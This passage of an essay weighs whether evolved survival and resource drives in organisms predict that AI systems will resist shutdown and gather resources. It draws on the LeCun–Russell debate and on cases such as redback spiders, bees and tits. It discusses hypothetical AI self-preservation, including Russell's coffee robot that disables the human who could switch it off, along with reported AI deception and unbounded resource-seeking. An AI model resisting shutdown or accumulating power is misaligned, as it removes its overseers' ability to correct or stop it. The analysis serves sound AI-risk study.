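# Evolved self-preservation and resource-seeking as evidence about the goals of AI systems

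## The argument and its terms

Almost every living thing acts in ways that keep it alive and supply it with food, water or light, and many animals also compete with their own kind for rank. Biologists explain these dispositions by natural selection. People have long asked whether machines could come to share them. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, traces the question to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Some researchers now expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to resist shutdown and gather resources and power, even if developers optimise them for something quite different. The behaviour of organisms is often used as evidence for this expectation.

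Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. Nearly all organisms have drives to survive and to acquire resources, and many have a drive to dominate others.
2. An optimisation process, natural selection, produced those drives.
3. An optimisation process, training, also produces advanced AI systems.
4. So advanced AI systems will probably have drives to survive, acquire and dominate.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, because the last step is an induction from one kind of product to another. The argument depends heavily on the word "optimisation", which covers any process that changes something step by step and keeps the changes that score better on some measure. An engineer who trims a bridge design until it uses as little steel as possible is also optimising, but nobody expects the bridge to try to preserve itself. The inference therefore needs a further similarity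 between natural selection and AI training, or between organisms and AI systems.

### Drives, goals, selection and training

A drive is a standing disposition to bring about or maintain some state, such as being fed, across many situations. The term doesn't imply feeling, so it can apply to plants as well as animals. Heylighen (2026) gives an example of each in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*: a thirsty animal travels far to find a water hole, and a plant sends its roots deeper towards the remaining moisture.

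A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For someone who takes a bus to visit a friend, catching the bus is an instrumental goal. AI systems have already acquired instrumental goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents learned to use scattered objects as tools while learning to play hide and seek.

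Hunger and fear work more like final goals. Hunger moves an animal to eat directly, without any calculation that eating will serve a later purpose. The self-preservation and resource-seeking that most researchers predict for AI are instrumental. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) emphasizes this difference, arguing that an organism's drive to survive is intrinsic to its metabolism, while an AI system has at most a "calculation about survival". Even if that is right, an AI system could still protect itself, just as a chess program protects its queen without dreading its loss. The practical difference is that an instrumental goal should lapse once it stops serving the final one, whereas an animal keeps avoiding death after it has finished whatever it was doing.

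Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as continuing to operate and getting resources. For example, a program that trades shares and a robot that fetches coffee have unrelated purposes, but both fail if someone switches them off too early.

Boudry and Friederich restate the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's standard minimal definition of natural selection. It requires that individuals vary, that the variants differ in fitness (their expected contribution to later generations), and that offspring inherit the differences. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic meet all three conditions. Some resist the drug better than others, the resistant ones leave more descendants, and those descendants inherit the resistance.

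AI training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve a quantity chosen by its developers, called the training objective. A language model, for instance, receives the beginning of a sentence and predicts the next word, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable. In reinforcement learning, the objective is reward. A game-playing system tries moves, and training makes the moves that led to points more likely. Neither objective, as described, contains a term for the model's continued existence.

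### Three arguments with one conclusion

There are at least three arguments that AI systems will try to preserve themselves, and people who invoke evolution often fail to keep them separate.

The analogy from organisms is the numbered inference above. It treats animals and plants as a sample of what optimisation produces and extends the pattern to a new case. The inference is stronger the more closely the new case resembles organisms. Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent aliens would very likely be products of natural selection, or creations of something that was, so it would be reasonable to expect them to be selfish and hungry for power. Optimists reply that AI's origins are too different from those of organisms to support the same expectation.

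The argument from means-end reasoning does not depend on evolution. It assumes that a system pursues some goal, that it can work out the consequences of its actions, and that being stopped would usually prevent it from reaching the goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known forms. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, gave a short version in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. He said that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered in the same essay that people do not operate this way. Someone asked to get a cup of coffee, she said, does not start amassing resources to make sure that nobody can interfere. Her reply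 does not dispute that survival is useful, only that an intelligent system will pursue whatever would be useful. Like the argument from evolution, it draws its evidence from an evolved animal, but it uses that evidence against the prediction that AI systems will seek survival and resources.

The selection argument is that AI systems are themselves evolving, or soon will be. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, is its main statement. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a conditional version, saying that if developers program such systems incorrectly, natural selection will "favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". The argument applies Lewontin's conditions literally to populations of AI systems, and it could hold even if those systems ended up with traits unlike any animal's. *A mathematical theory of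 evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that AI systems that design their successors will evolve, but in a way radically different from biological evolution.

Different facts would defeat each of these arguments. Showing that training is unlike natural selection would weaken the analogy but would not affect the means-end argument. The means-end argument does not apply to a system that forms no plans, though selection could still shape such a system if it were one of many competing variants. Firm human control over which systems get copied would weaken the selection argument, but a single system could still reason its way to resisting shutdown.

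### Evolution as a warning and as a reassurance

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari cited four billion years of evolution as proof that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He said that AI agents had shown within the past four years that they could come to want to survive, and that they already knew how to lie (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

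Harari uses evolution only to link wanting to survive with learning to deceive. He presents AI's will to survive as a recent observation, not as an inference from evolution. His generalisation about deceit is too strong, because although deception is common in nature, an oak keeps itself alive for centuries without learning to deceive. Quanta Magazine suggests that he offered "a skewed view of evolution". It also disputes his observation about AI, because in a test often cited as evidence of a survival instinct, researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs. If that objection holds, his conclusion loses its support, since his claim about evolution does not address whether AI systems want to survive.

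Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, had earlier drawn reassurance from the same biology in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published on Scientific American's blog network in September 2019. They argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. In organisms, intelligence is tied to the goal of survival because natural selection built it for that purpose. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun argued that people expect machines to crave power because human ancestors were primates, among whom intelligence helped to win rank.

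Zador and LeCun supported the point with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The elephants are some evidence for that claim about dominance, but not for a similar claim about survival, since females feed and avoid danger as persistently as males. The inference from "AI did not evolve" to "AI has no survival instinct" is also incomplete, because it rules out only one possible cause of self-preservation.

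### The exchange over the coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, their probable results and the rewards. The agent earns reward only by fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy, the rule for action that earns the most expected reward, includes pressing the button, even though, as Russell stressed, the model contains "no built-in survival instinct".

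Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1, which is better for any *p* above zero. If pressing also lowers the expected value by *c*, then pressing is better only when *c* is smaller than *p*.

Many of the objections amount to ways of making *c* large. Zador said that attacking humans invites retaliation, and that people could build protector robots. He added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter would have endless gentler options, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. LeCun proposed safeguard terms in the objective and a mechanism for adding new ones when bad behaviour appears. He compared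 leaving them out to building cars without brakes. He also said that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. Even a very intelligent machine, he argued, remains open to physical attack, and a specialised second machine could defeat a rogue one.

Russell replied that developers put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell took this as proof of his point, while LeCun saw it as the ordinary correction of a side effect. The example is weaker evidence than either of them thought. It shows that a wrong objective can reach billions of people and that a company can later replace it. But a click-maximising algorithm had no means of obstructing its replacement, so the example doesn't test the coffee robot argument, which is about obstruction.

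LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, and he cited the lack of domination in non-social animals such as orangutans as evidence. His argument concerns the strength of drives, which Russell's model leaves out. But orangutans are a poor test of it. An ape that lives mostly alone has few others to dominate and perhaps little to gain from it, so the missing behaviour may only show that dominance is of no use to orangutans. The article itself had also noted that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.

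Both sides made concessions. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives and that designing good objectives is hard, but he denied that the risk of accidentally building an existential threat was high. Zador agreed that value alignment, the problem of giving machines objectives that match human values, is important and unsolved. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the thread, agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over a machine's objectives than over each other's, and thought such machines were not imminent. Russell conceded least, though he did insist that his result concerned the model as he had defined it. This is a narrower claim than his earlier remark, quoted in the thread, that a machine with any goal has a reason to preserve itself.

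By the end of the thread, nobody was defending the article's original inference. The participants had moved from arguing about whether self-preservation can arise without evolution to arguing about whether people would reliably prevent or correct it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the thread as TurnTrout, complained that everyone should instead have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal for a system, or that the system will learn to seek it, given one's beliefs about the system's objective.

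In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the leading companies as focused on building agents that plan and act on their own, and they argue that self-preservation is likely to emerge whatever the initial goal. Bengio now proposes an AI system that would explain the world and, as Fortune (2026) reports, have no goals of its own. The 2025 paper also suggests that a model that learns by imitating human text might pick up human self-preservation, a possibility the 2019 article did not consider. Evolution would then be a distant cause of self-preservation in AI, and the argument would not depend on an analogy.

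Heylighen still holds a version of the 2019 view. He argues that language models lack any intrinsic motivation to survive or compete, because they produce outputs for others and get their goals from users' prompts, whereas an organism must constantly rebuild itself or die. He accepts that models absorb human values from text, so he has to explain why they would absorb human ethics but not the human attachment to staying alive. His explanation is that a model has no precarious existence of its own to maintain. This is a fair reason to doubt that models have an animal-like drive to survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would imitate human self-preservation.

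### What the analogy would have to add

Means-end reasoning and the selection argument do not depend on the animal record, so the analogy matters only if it adds something they lack. Natural selection directly favours survival and reproduction, so we would expect it to produce survival drives whether or not optimisation for other things also produces them. The analogy is therefore informative only if organisms do at least some of what they do to survive and acquire resources because survival and resources are useful for other ends. AI training would also have to share whatever feature is responsible, such as tasks long enough that an interruption or a shortage of resources lowers the score.

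The record would also have to bear on a question that means-end reasoning leaves open. That reasoning describes what a capable planner would do with a given goal. It doesn't show whether a step-by-step process of adjustment tends to produce such planners or simpler dispositions with the same effect, or how strong those dispositions would be against competing ones. Organisms could be evidence on that, including those in which a drive is weak or missing. But if AI systems come to vary, copy themselves and compete for the means to do so, selection theory will apply to them directly, and the argument will no longer depend on their resemblance to animals.

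## When evolution favours self-preservation and when it does not

The argument from organisms starts from the premise that nearly all of them have a drive to survive. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a survival drive, because a bacterium, a plant and a mammal keep themselves alive in very different ways.

### What counts as a survival drive

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in short straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds earlier. When a nutrient is getting more concentrated, it tumbles less and keeps going the same way, and when a harmful chemical is, it tumbles more. As a result, it drifts towards food and away from poison. Plants can't move away from danger, but they close the pores in their leaves during a drought, and many produce bitter or toxic compounds when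 an insect chews them. A rat that has learned to associate a sound with an electric shock freezes when it hears the sound, and its heart rate and hormone levels change.

*As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) argues that fear does not explain why a rat freezes. LeDoux is a neuroscientist who spent much of his career tracing the pathways behind such behaviour in rats. They run through the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that popular accounts call the fear centre. He prefers to call them a "defensive survival circuit", which detects threats and sets off defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it. He thinks felt fear comes from the cortex, which interprets the situation. When experimenters showed people threatening images too briefly for them to notice, the amygdala and the body responded, but the people reported no fear. Some patients with a damaged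 amygdala can also still have emotional experiences.

Other neuroscientists think the same deep circuits produce both the behaviour and the feeling. The premise about survival drives doesn't depend on who is right, since a drive need not involve feeling. LeDoux extends his point to single cells, which approach food without hunger and avoid harmful molecules without fear. *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, a commentary on this literature, criticises a researcher for citing his earlier work to support the idea that bacteria have rudimentary emotion.

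Practically every living thing has a survival drive if the term covers any response that tends to keep an organism alive, because lineages without such responses would have died out. If the term requires a circuit of nerve cells that detects threats, flies and rats have a survival drive, but plants and bacteria, which make up most of life, do not. If it requires a felt fear of death, humans may be the only clear case. So survival drives are close to universal only in the broadest sense of the term, which is also the least informative about AI.

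Even in a mammal, the survival drive is a collection of narrower drives. LeDoux points out that all organisms must manage energy, regulate their fluids, defend themselves and reproduce, but each species does so in ways that suit its body. A rat has separate mechanisms for hunger, thirst, cold and predators, and none of them requires a general aim of staying alive. Such collections also miss some dangers. Many people fear spiders more than cigarettes, although cigarettes kill far more people.

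### When selection favours taking a risk

Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide their time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. These compete because the fat that a fish turns into eggs can't also keep it alive through the winter. Biologists who use the theory therefore measure the value of survival by how many offspring it leads to.

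Suppose that an animal can do something that brings it *b* extra offspring now but raises its chance of dying by *d*. If it lives, it can expect *V* more offspring over the rest of its life, which is its reproductive value. Selection favours taking the risk when

*b* > *d* × *V*.

For example, suppose a bird would have two more chicks on average in later years, and defending its nest against a predator carries a 10% chance of death. The risk reduces its future offspring by an average of 0.2 chicks (0.1 × 2), so selection favours defending the nest if that saves more than 0.2 chicks on average. If death is certain, *d* is 1, and the act has to bring more offspring than the animal could otherwise expect from the rest of its life. The formula treats all offspring as equal, but in a growing population early offspring count for more because they start breeding sooner.

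In this formula, staying alive matters only because it makes later offspring possible. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1966 what this implies for ageing. In a population of constant size, for example, 100 newborns might produce 50 offspring in their first breeding season, 30 in their second and 20 in their third, then stop breeding. A gene that kills its carriers before the first season prevents all of their reproduction. One that kills them before the second season prevents half of it, and one that kills them before the third prevents a fifth. A gene that kills them after the third season prevents none, so selection doesn't remove it. Selection for survival is therefore strongest up to the start of breeding and weakens afterwards. Because the calculation counts only offspring, it understates the value of older animals that help to raise their young or their grandchildren.

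A related prediction, called terminal investment, is that older parents should put more effort into their current young, because they have less future reproduction to protect. Fisher and Blomberg (2011) explain in *Costs of Reproduction and Terminal Investment by Females in a Semelparous Marsupial* that a convincing test has to show both that mothers put in more effort as they age and that this effort lowers their own fitness, and researchers have rarely shown both.

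In 1994 the mathematical biologist Colin Clark described the asset-protection principle, which treats an animal's expected future reproduction as an asset. The larger the asset, the more careful the animal should be with it. Suppose a feeding trip carries a 1% chance of death. A well-fed bird that expects four more chicks loses 0.04 chicks on average by going, while a starving bird that expects half a chick loses only 0.005 and needs the meal more. So two animals with the same evolutionary history can differ greatly in how much risk they should accept.

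### The male redback spider

The male redback, an Australian relative of the black widow, is much smaller than the female. According to the University of Toronto Scarborough, where the biologist Maydianne Andrade studies the species, he mates by standing on the female's abdomen and inserting one of his two sperm-carrying organs. A few seconds later he uses it as a pivot for a headstand, then turns over and lands with his back against her fangs. In most matings she begins to digest him almost at once, while he is still transferring sperm. *Functional morphology of immature mating in a widow spider* reports that females attack a male only if he takes up this position, so the somersault brings on his death. Andrade told University of Toronto Magazine that saying the spider acts "deliberately" is shorthand and implies no thought.

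*Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (Andrade, 1996) found that males benefit in two ways when the female eats them. A male that is eaten copulates for longer and fertilises more of the female's eggs, and she is then more likely to reject other males. Together these effects roughly double his paternity.

Whether evolution favours self-sacrifice in male redback spiders depends on the future mating opportunities a male gives up by dying. *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders* (Andrade, 2003) measured these in the field with two observational studies and a release experiment. More than 80% of males died without finding a potential mate. Even without cannibalism, a male could expect fewer than one mating opportunity in his life, and being large or in good condition did not significantly improve his prospects.

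To put these figures into the formula, let the paternity of a male that survives mating be 1. A male that the female eats gets 2, so the gain from dying (*b*) is 1. Suppose that looking for a second female is as dangerous as looking for the first, which gives a survivor at most a 20% chance of finding one. If he then sacrifices himself to her, he can expect 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If he instead survives each mating and keeps searching, he can expect 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on, which adds up to 0.25. His reproductive value is the larger of the two, 0.4, which is well below the gain of 1. The chance of finding another female would have to reach 50% for survival to be as good as sacrifice. Only about 65% of matings end in cannibalism, but this doesn't change the comparison, because a male that the female spares neither gains the extra paternity nor loses his future.

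Andrade reached the same conclusion in her own analysis, where she assumed that males stay fertile throughout their lives. The assumption matters because other researchers had argued that redback males are effectively sterile after one mating, in which case they would lose nothing by sacrificing themselves. She suggested that sterility and self-sacrifice may both have evolved because second matings were so rare.

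Some researchers dispute that male self-sacrifice requires a low chance of finding a second mate. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) reviews work by Fromhage, Elgar and Schneider showing that it can evolve in spiders without low male survival. Schneider and Fromhage also argued that males' defences against rivals imply fierce competition, which males wouldn't face if they seldom found females. The formula is consistent with both accounts, since a large gain in paternity can outweigh the loss of greater future reproduction. In redbacks, though, Andrade's measurements show that males have little future reproduction to lose.

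Whether males sacrifice themselves also depends on the female's stage of development. *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders* reports that male redbacks and brown widows, the two widow species that somersault, do not do so when they mate with females one moult away from adulthood. Yong (2016), in *How Male Widow Spiders Avoid Being Cannibalized During Sex*, describes how males avoid being eaten by choosing these females. Female wasp spiders also eat their mates, but Uhl, Zimmer and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting a moment of weakness*, found that 97% of males survived mating with a moulting female, which can hardly move, compared with 20% in ordinary matings. Paternity was similar in both kinds of mating. Some males therefore avoid dying when they can still father offspring.

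But spiders don't recalculate the odds at every encounter. Cory and Schneider (2018), in *Mate availability does not influence mating strategies in males*, tested whether male wasp spiders sacrifice themselves more readily when females are scarce, as the theory would suggest, and found that the supply of females made no difference. Selection seems to have given these males rules that worked on average for their ancestors, and the rules respond to some circumstances but not others.

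### Animals that breed once and die

Biologists call reproducing only once semelparity. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found reports of it in around 5,000 of the million or so named animal species, about 0.5%. Based on the formula, it could evolve in two ways. An organism may have so little chance of reproducing later that it has no reason to hold anything back, or an all-out effort may produce so many offspring that it outweighs even a good chance of reproducing later.

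Pacific salmon fit the first description. They swim from the sea to the headwaters of rivers to spawn, and the journey is so demanding that few adults would be likely to complete it twice. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that salmon and trout species that breed once spend more than 70% of their energy reserves on reproduction, while related species that breed repeatedly spend less than 60%. Crespi and Teo compared 12 sea-going species with seven freshwater populations and found that the freshwater fish, which travel only short distances to breed, survive to breed again. A later analysis of 363 populations also linked breeding only once to conditions that are dangerous for adult females. Breeding also varies within species. Male chinook salmon that do not migrate can breed more than once, and some males from hatcheries have recovered to spawn a second and even a third time.

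The antechinus, a small insect-eating marsupial from Australia, fits the second case. All the males mate in one short rut at about eleven months old, with each mating lasting 12 to 14 hours, and are dead two or three weeks later. Rising testosterone triggers a surge of stress hormones that the body can't control. The immune system collapses, muscle breaks down and the animal bleeds internally. This happens however often a male has mated, so exhaustion alone doesn't explain the deaths, and only castrated males escape it. Males also forage less during the rut, according to *Response of the Agile Antechinus to Habitat Edge, Configuration and Condition*, and eventually can't find enough food to maintain themselves.

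Females mate with several males, whose sperm then compete, and males that invest more in this competition father more young. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez compared 52 species of insect-eating marsupials and reported that males were less likely to survive mating in species with larger testes and longer copulations, both signs of stronger sperm competition. A dangerous environment doesn't explain the males' deaths, because females share their home ranges and nests yet can live for two years and breed twice.

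Putting a lot of energy into reproduction does not by itself produce either pattern. An Antarctic sea star uses up its reserves while brooding its young for months and needs two years to recover, but it breeds again because adults have a good chance of living that long. A desert wood rat in Death Valley is perhaps the clearest case of selection favouring offspring over survival. Large females have the most young, but in very hot summers their size kills them after they have raised a litter. In models, smaller females survived to breed again but still left fewer offspring over two seasons.

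These cases are weaker evidence about survival drives than the redback is. A spawning salmon's body breaks down without the salmon seeking danger, and a male antechinus presumably still runs from an owl. Selection has stopped favouring the upkeep of the body and, in the antechinus, some of the feeding. Adult mayflies cannot eat at all, because they have no working mouthparts or gut. They starve within days, after months or years of feeding underwater as nymphs.

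### Dying for relatives

A honeybee worker has a barbed sting that catches in a mammal's skin. When she pulls away, the sting tears out of her abdomen and she dies. She has usually had no offspring and gains none by stinging, so the formula for risks and later offspring can't explain why she stings.

Hamilton had supplied the missing part in 1964. *The Meaning of Death*, which applies his reasoning to parasites, explains that genes reach later generations through an individual's own offspring and also through those of its relatives. Selection favours a costly act on behalf of others when

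*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the reproduction the actor gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike the two are genetically than individuals in the population are on average. It can reach 1 between members of a single clone and is 0 between random strangers.

A worker bee seldom lays eggs, so her *c* is close to zero. By defending the nest she protects her mother, the queen, whose offspring are her siblings. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters with a relatedness of only 0.25, but that is enough when *c* is so low. The colony loses the food she would have collected, so her death has to protect more than her work would have added. She can usually sting another insect and live, because the barbs don't catch in the same way.

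Some bacteria destroy themselves when they are infected by a phage, a type of virus. Otherwise the phage would copy itself inside the cell and then burst it open, releasing the copies among neighbouring cells. *Altruism can evolve when relatedness is low* (Refardt, Bergmiller and Kümmerli, 2013) found that in *E. coli* this self-destruction greatly benefited the survivors, while the infected cells lost very little because they were about to die anyway. As an invented example, if an infected cell has a 1% chance of recovering and dividing, then *c*, the reproduction it gives up by destroying itself, is about 0.01. Even with a relatedness of just 0.1, evolution then favours self-destruction if it saves more than a tenth of a neighbour on average.

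*The evolution of mass cell suicide in bacterial warfare* describes a similar case in which the enemy is another colony of bacteria. Where two toxin-producing colonies met, about 94% of cells burst themselves, which helped their colony retaliate. The researchers then exposed non-bursting *E. coli* to the toxin and found that mass bursting happens when cells are going to die anyway. They compare this with suicidal attacks by social insects, where the attackers also have little chance of reproducing.

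Self-destruction usually spreads only when neighbours are relatives. Biba, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological determinants of altruism in prokaryote antivirus defense*, modelled bacteria that could fight a virus with immunity, self-destruction or both. In most of the conditions they studied, self-destruction took over only if the population was divided into groups that rarely mixed. Under some conditions, however, it made almost no difference to fitness and could persist even in a well-mixed population, which suggests that it isn't always a sacrifice. In an earlier model, *Immunity, suicide or both?*, cells that destroyed themselves only after their immune defences had failed outcompeted cells that did so at once.

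Biba and colleagues also examined the genomes of 5,121 species of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Species with twice as much DNA for immunity tended to have only about 1.5 times as much for self-destruction. The model predicts such a shift towards immunity where viruses are more common, perhaps because saving a neighbour from one virus helps less if another will soon arrive.

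It isn't certain that all these cells die. Fernández-García and Wood (2023), in *Phage-Defense Systems Are Unlikely to Cause Cell Suicide*, argue that the systems slow the cell's metabolism, which hinders the phage without killing the cell. The genome survey can't be used to settle this, because it counted systems that cause dormancy together with those that cause death. But Berryhill, Manuel and colleagues (2023), in *The ecological consequences and evolution of retron-mediated suicide*, describe one system in *E. coli* that kills the infected cell and the phage with it. Even so, a cell that is already doomed loses almost nothing by dying early, so the bacteria are a weaker exception than the redback.

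### A conditional form of instrumental convergence

Organisms tend to preserve themselves to the extent that doing so helps them or their relatives reproduce. This claim risks being circular, because a biologist who looks hard enough can often find some benefit in an animal's death. The best protection is to compare related species that differ in how they breed, but few such comparisons exist. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found proposed explanations for about 1,020 of the roughly 5,000 species that breed once. About 930 of these are octopuses, squid and their relatives, which share a single hypothesis that nobody has tested in this way. Researchers have made formal comparisons only in marsupials, salmon and trout, earwigs and spiders. The pattern is well supported in theory and in a few groups of animals, and plausible elsewhere.

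The evidence from evolution fits the conditional version of instrumental convergence better than the universal one. In the universal version, a capable system will try to preserve itself whatever its goal is. In the conditional version, it will do so to the extent that its continued existence serves the goal better than the alternatives. If reproduction stands in for the goal, the universal version predicts self-preservation in the redback and the stinging bee, and we don't find it. The conditional version is consistent with both animals. It also fits Stuart Russell's coffee robot. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has nothing left to protect, like Hamilton's animals after their last breeding season. If another robot would fetch the coffee just as well, switching this one off does little harm to the goal, much as a bee's death does little to reduce the spread of her genes when thousands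 of her sisters survive.

Reproduction is only a stand-in for a goal, since a spider doesn't pursue it the way a planner would. The organisms illustrate which circumstances make survival useful, and those circumstances are very common. The great majority of animal species are not known to breed only once, and even a Pacific salmon spends years feeding and avoiding predators before it spawns. Under the conditional version, an agent would have similar reasons to stay in existence if its goal took a long time and nobody else would pursue that goal in its place.

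The male redback still protects his life for as long as that helps him reproduce. While the female is eating him, he draws his vital organs into the front of his body, where they are safer, so he lives long enough to transfer more sperm.

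## How far animals seek resources and dominance

Besides a drive to survive, the argument from organisms depends on nearly all organisms having a drive to acquire resources and many having a drive to dominate others. All organisms take in energy and materials, but most animals stop long before the supply runs out, and some live together without a clear dominance ranking.

### Why most animals stop

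A lion that has just eaten a large meal will usually ignore a zebra that it would have chased the day before. Biologists call this satiation, when having enough of something switches off the drive to get more. This is partly physical, since a full stomach can't hold more. It also has an evolutionary explanation, which is that each further unit of food adds less to fitness than the one before. The first mouthfuls keep an animal from starving, while the last ones turn into fat that it may never need. Carrying, storing and guarding a surplus can also lower fitness, so selection favours stopping when these losses would outweigh the benefit of more food.

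The best evidence comes from tits, small birds that weigh between 8 and 20 g. Brodin (2025) explains in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* that they lose heat quickly and have only short winter days in which to find food, so they have good reason to put on fat. But fat slows a bird's take-off and makes it less agile when a hawk attacks.

Suppose that a bird with no fat has a 32% chance of starving over the winter and that each half gram of fat halves this chance. Suppose also that a hawk has a 5% chance of catching it, and that each half gram adds 3 percentage points. With these invented figures, the risks are as follows (adding them slightly overstates the total):

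| Fat carried | Risk of starving | Risk from hawks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 32% | 5% | 37% |
| 0.5 g | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| 1 g | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| 1.5 g | 4% | 14% | 18% |
| 2 g | 2% | 17% | 19% |

The bird does best with 1.5 g of fat. The first half gram lowers its risk of starving by 16 points. The fourth half gram lowers that risk by only 2 points and adds 3 points to the danger from hawks. If the hawks disappeared, the bird should get fatter.

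In the late 1950s, pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks across much of the centre and east of England. Researchers had been weighing great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, since 1947, and found that the birds became 0.9 g heavier on average, about 5% of their lean weight. When the hawks recovered in the 1970s, the tits lost the same amount. Repeated captures showed that individual birds had put on weight, so the change wasn't due to natural selection. Tits also got heavier in other parts of Britain that had lost their hawks, but not where hawks remained. This comparison is important because other things also affect a tit's weight. *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, for example, links falling weights to climate change.

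Even without sparrowhawks, the tits stopped gaining weight after 0.9 g. Other predators may have remained, and fat has another disadvantage. *Seasonal differences in jump performance in the Svalbard rock ptarmigan* explains that a heavier bird uses more energy to move, so it must spend more time looking for food. Birds carry more fat where starvation is a greater danger than predation. Snowfinches, which live high in the mountains, are fattest in midwinter. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* suggests that they can carry this extra fat because predators are probably scarce at that altitude, although the study did not measure predation.

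A secure food supply also reduces the need for reserves. Willow tits spend the winter in small flocks with a strict ranking, and the dominant birds feed first. Brodin describes a study in which the dominant birds nevertheless carried about 0.5 g less fat than their subordinates. When the researchers removed the dominant birds, the others slimmed down to the same level, so willow tits do not simply eat as much as they can.

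### Animals that hoard

An animal that stores food outside its body doesn't have to carry the extra weight. A willow tit can hide 50,000 or more seeds and insects in a year, each in a separate place. Great tits and blue tits are about the same size and live through the same winters without storing food. They range more widely and eat almost anything edible.

Hoarding has other drawbacks. The birds can't guard thousands of hiding places, so they rely on concealment, and mountain chickadees avoid storing food in view of nuthatches, which might steal it. They also have to remember where they hid the food. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory, is about twice as large relative to body weight in the most specialised hoarders as in tits that don't hoard. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and Brodin suggests that the hoarders' better memory reduces their capacity for the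 problem-solving at which great tits excel. Hoarders also have to stay near their stores all winter, in territories that their flocks defend against other members of the species.

No non-human animal seems to accumulate without limit. A honeybee colony comes close. It keeps making honey as long as it has flowers to visit and room in the hive, and beekeepers exploit this by adding empty comb. But a colony in a hollow tree eventually runs out of room, and a strong colony also turns part of its surplus into a swarm that leaves to found another colony.

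In nature, surplus food goes into producing more offspring. Each additional descendant adds to fitness, however many there already are, and bacteria in a flask of sugar water will keep dividing until the sugar is gone. Individual animals stop acquiring food when more of it would no longer give them more descendants, or when getting and keeping it would take too much effort or risk. Their restraint therefore reflects the limits on what a body can do with food, and doesn't show that optimisation tends to produce modest goals.

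Many of these limits could be missing for an AI system. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a participant, Elliot Olds, imagined a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Money in an account doesn't rot or slow its owner down, and the owner can exchange it for almost anything. If the millionth dollar counts as much toward the goal as the first, the system would also never have enough. The remaining limits would be external, such as competition from other traders, transaction costs and the risk that people notice and intervene.

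An AI system has less reason to keep acquiring resources if its goal can be completed. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee gains nothing from a second cup. A spare coffee machine might still help in case the first one breaks, but if that raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, all further precautions together can add only 0.1 percentage points. Even a small drawback would then be enough to stop the robot from taking them. Evidence from animals is therefore a better guide to systems with goals like this one than to systems with open-ended goals, and in both cases much depends on how much effort and risk it takes to acquire resources.

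### What a pecking order is

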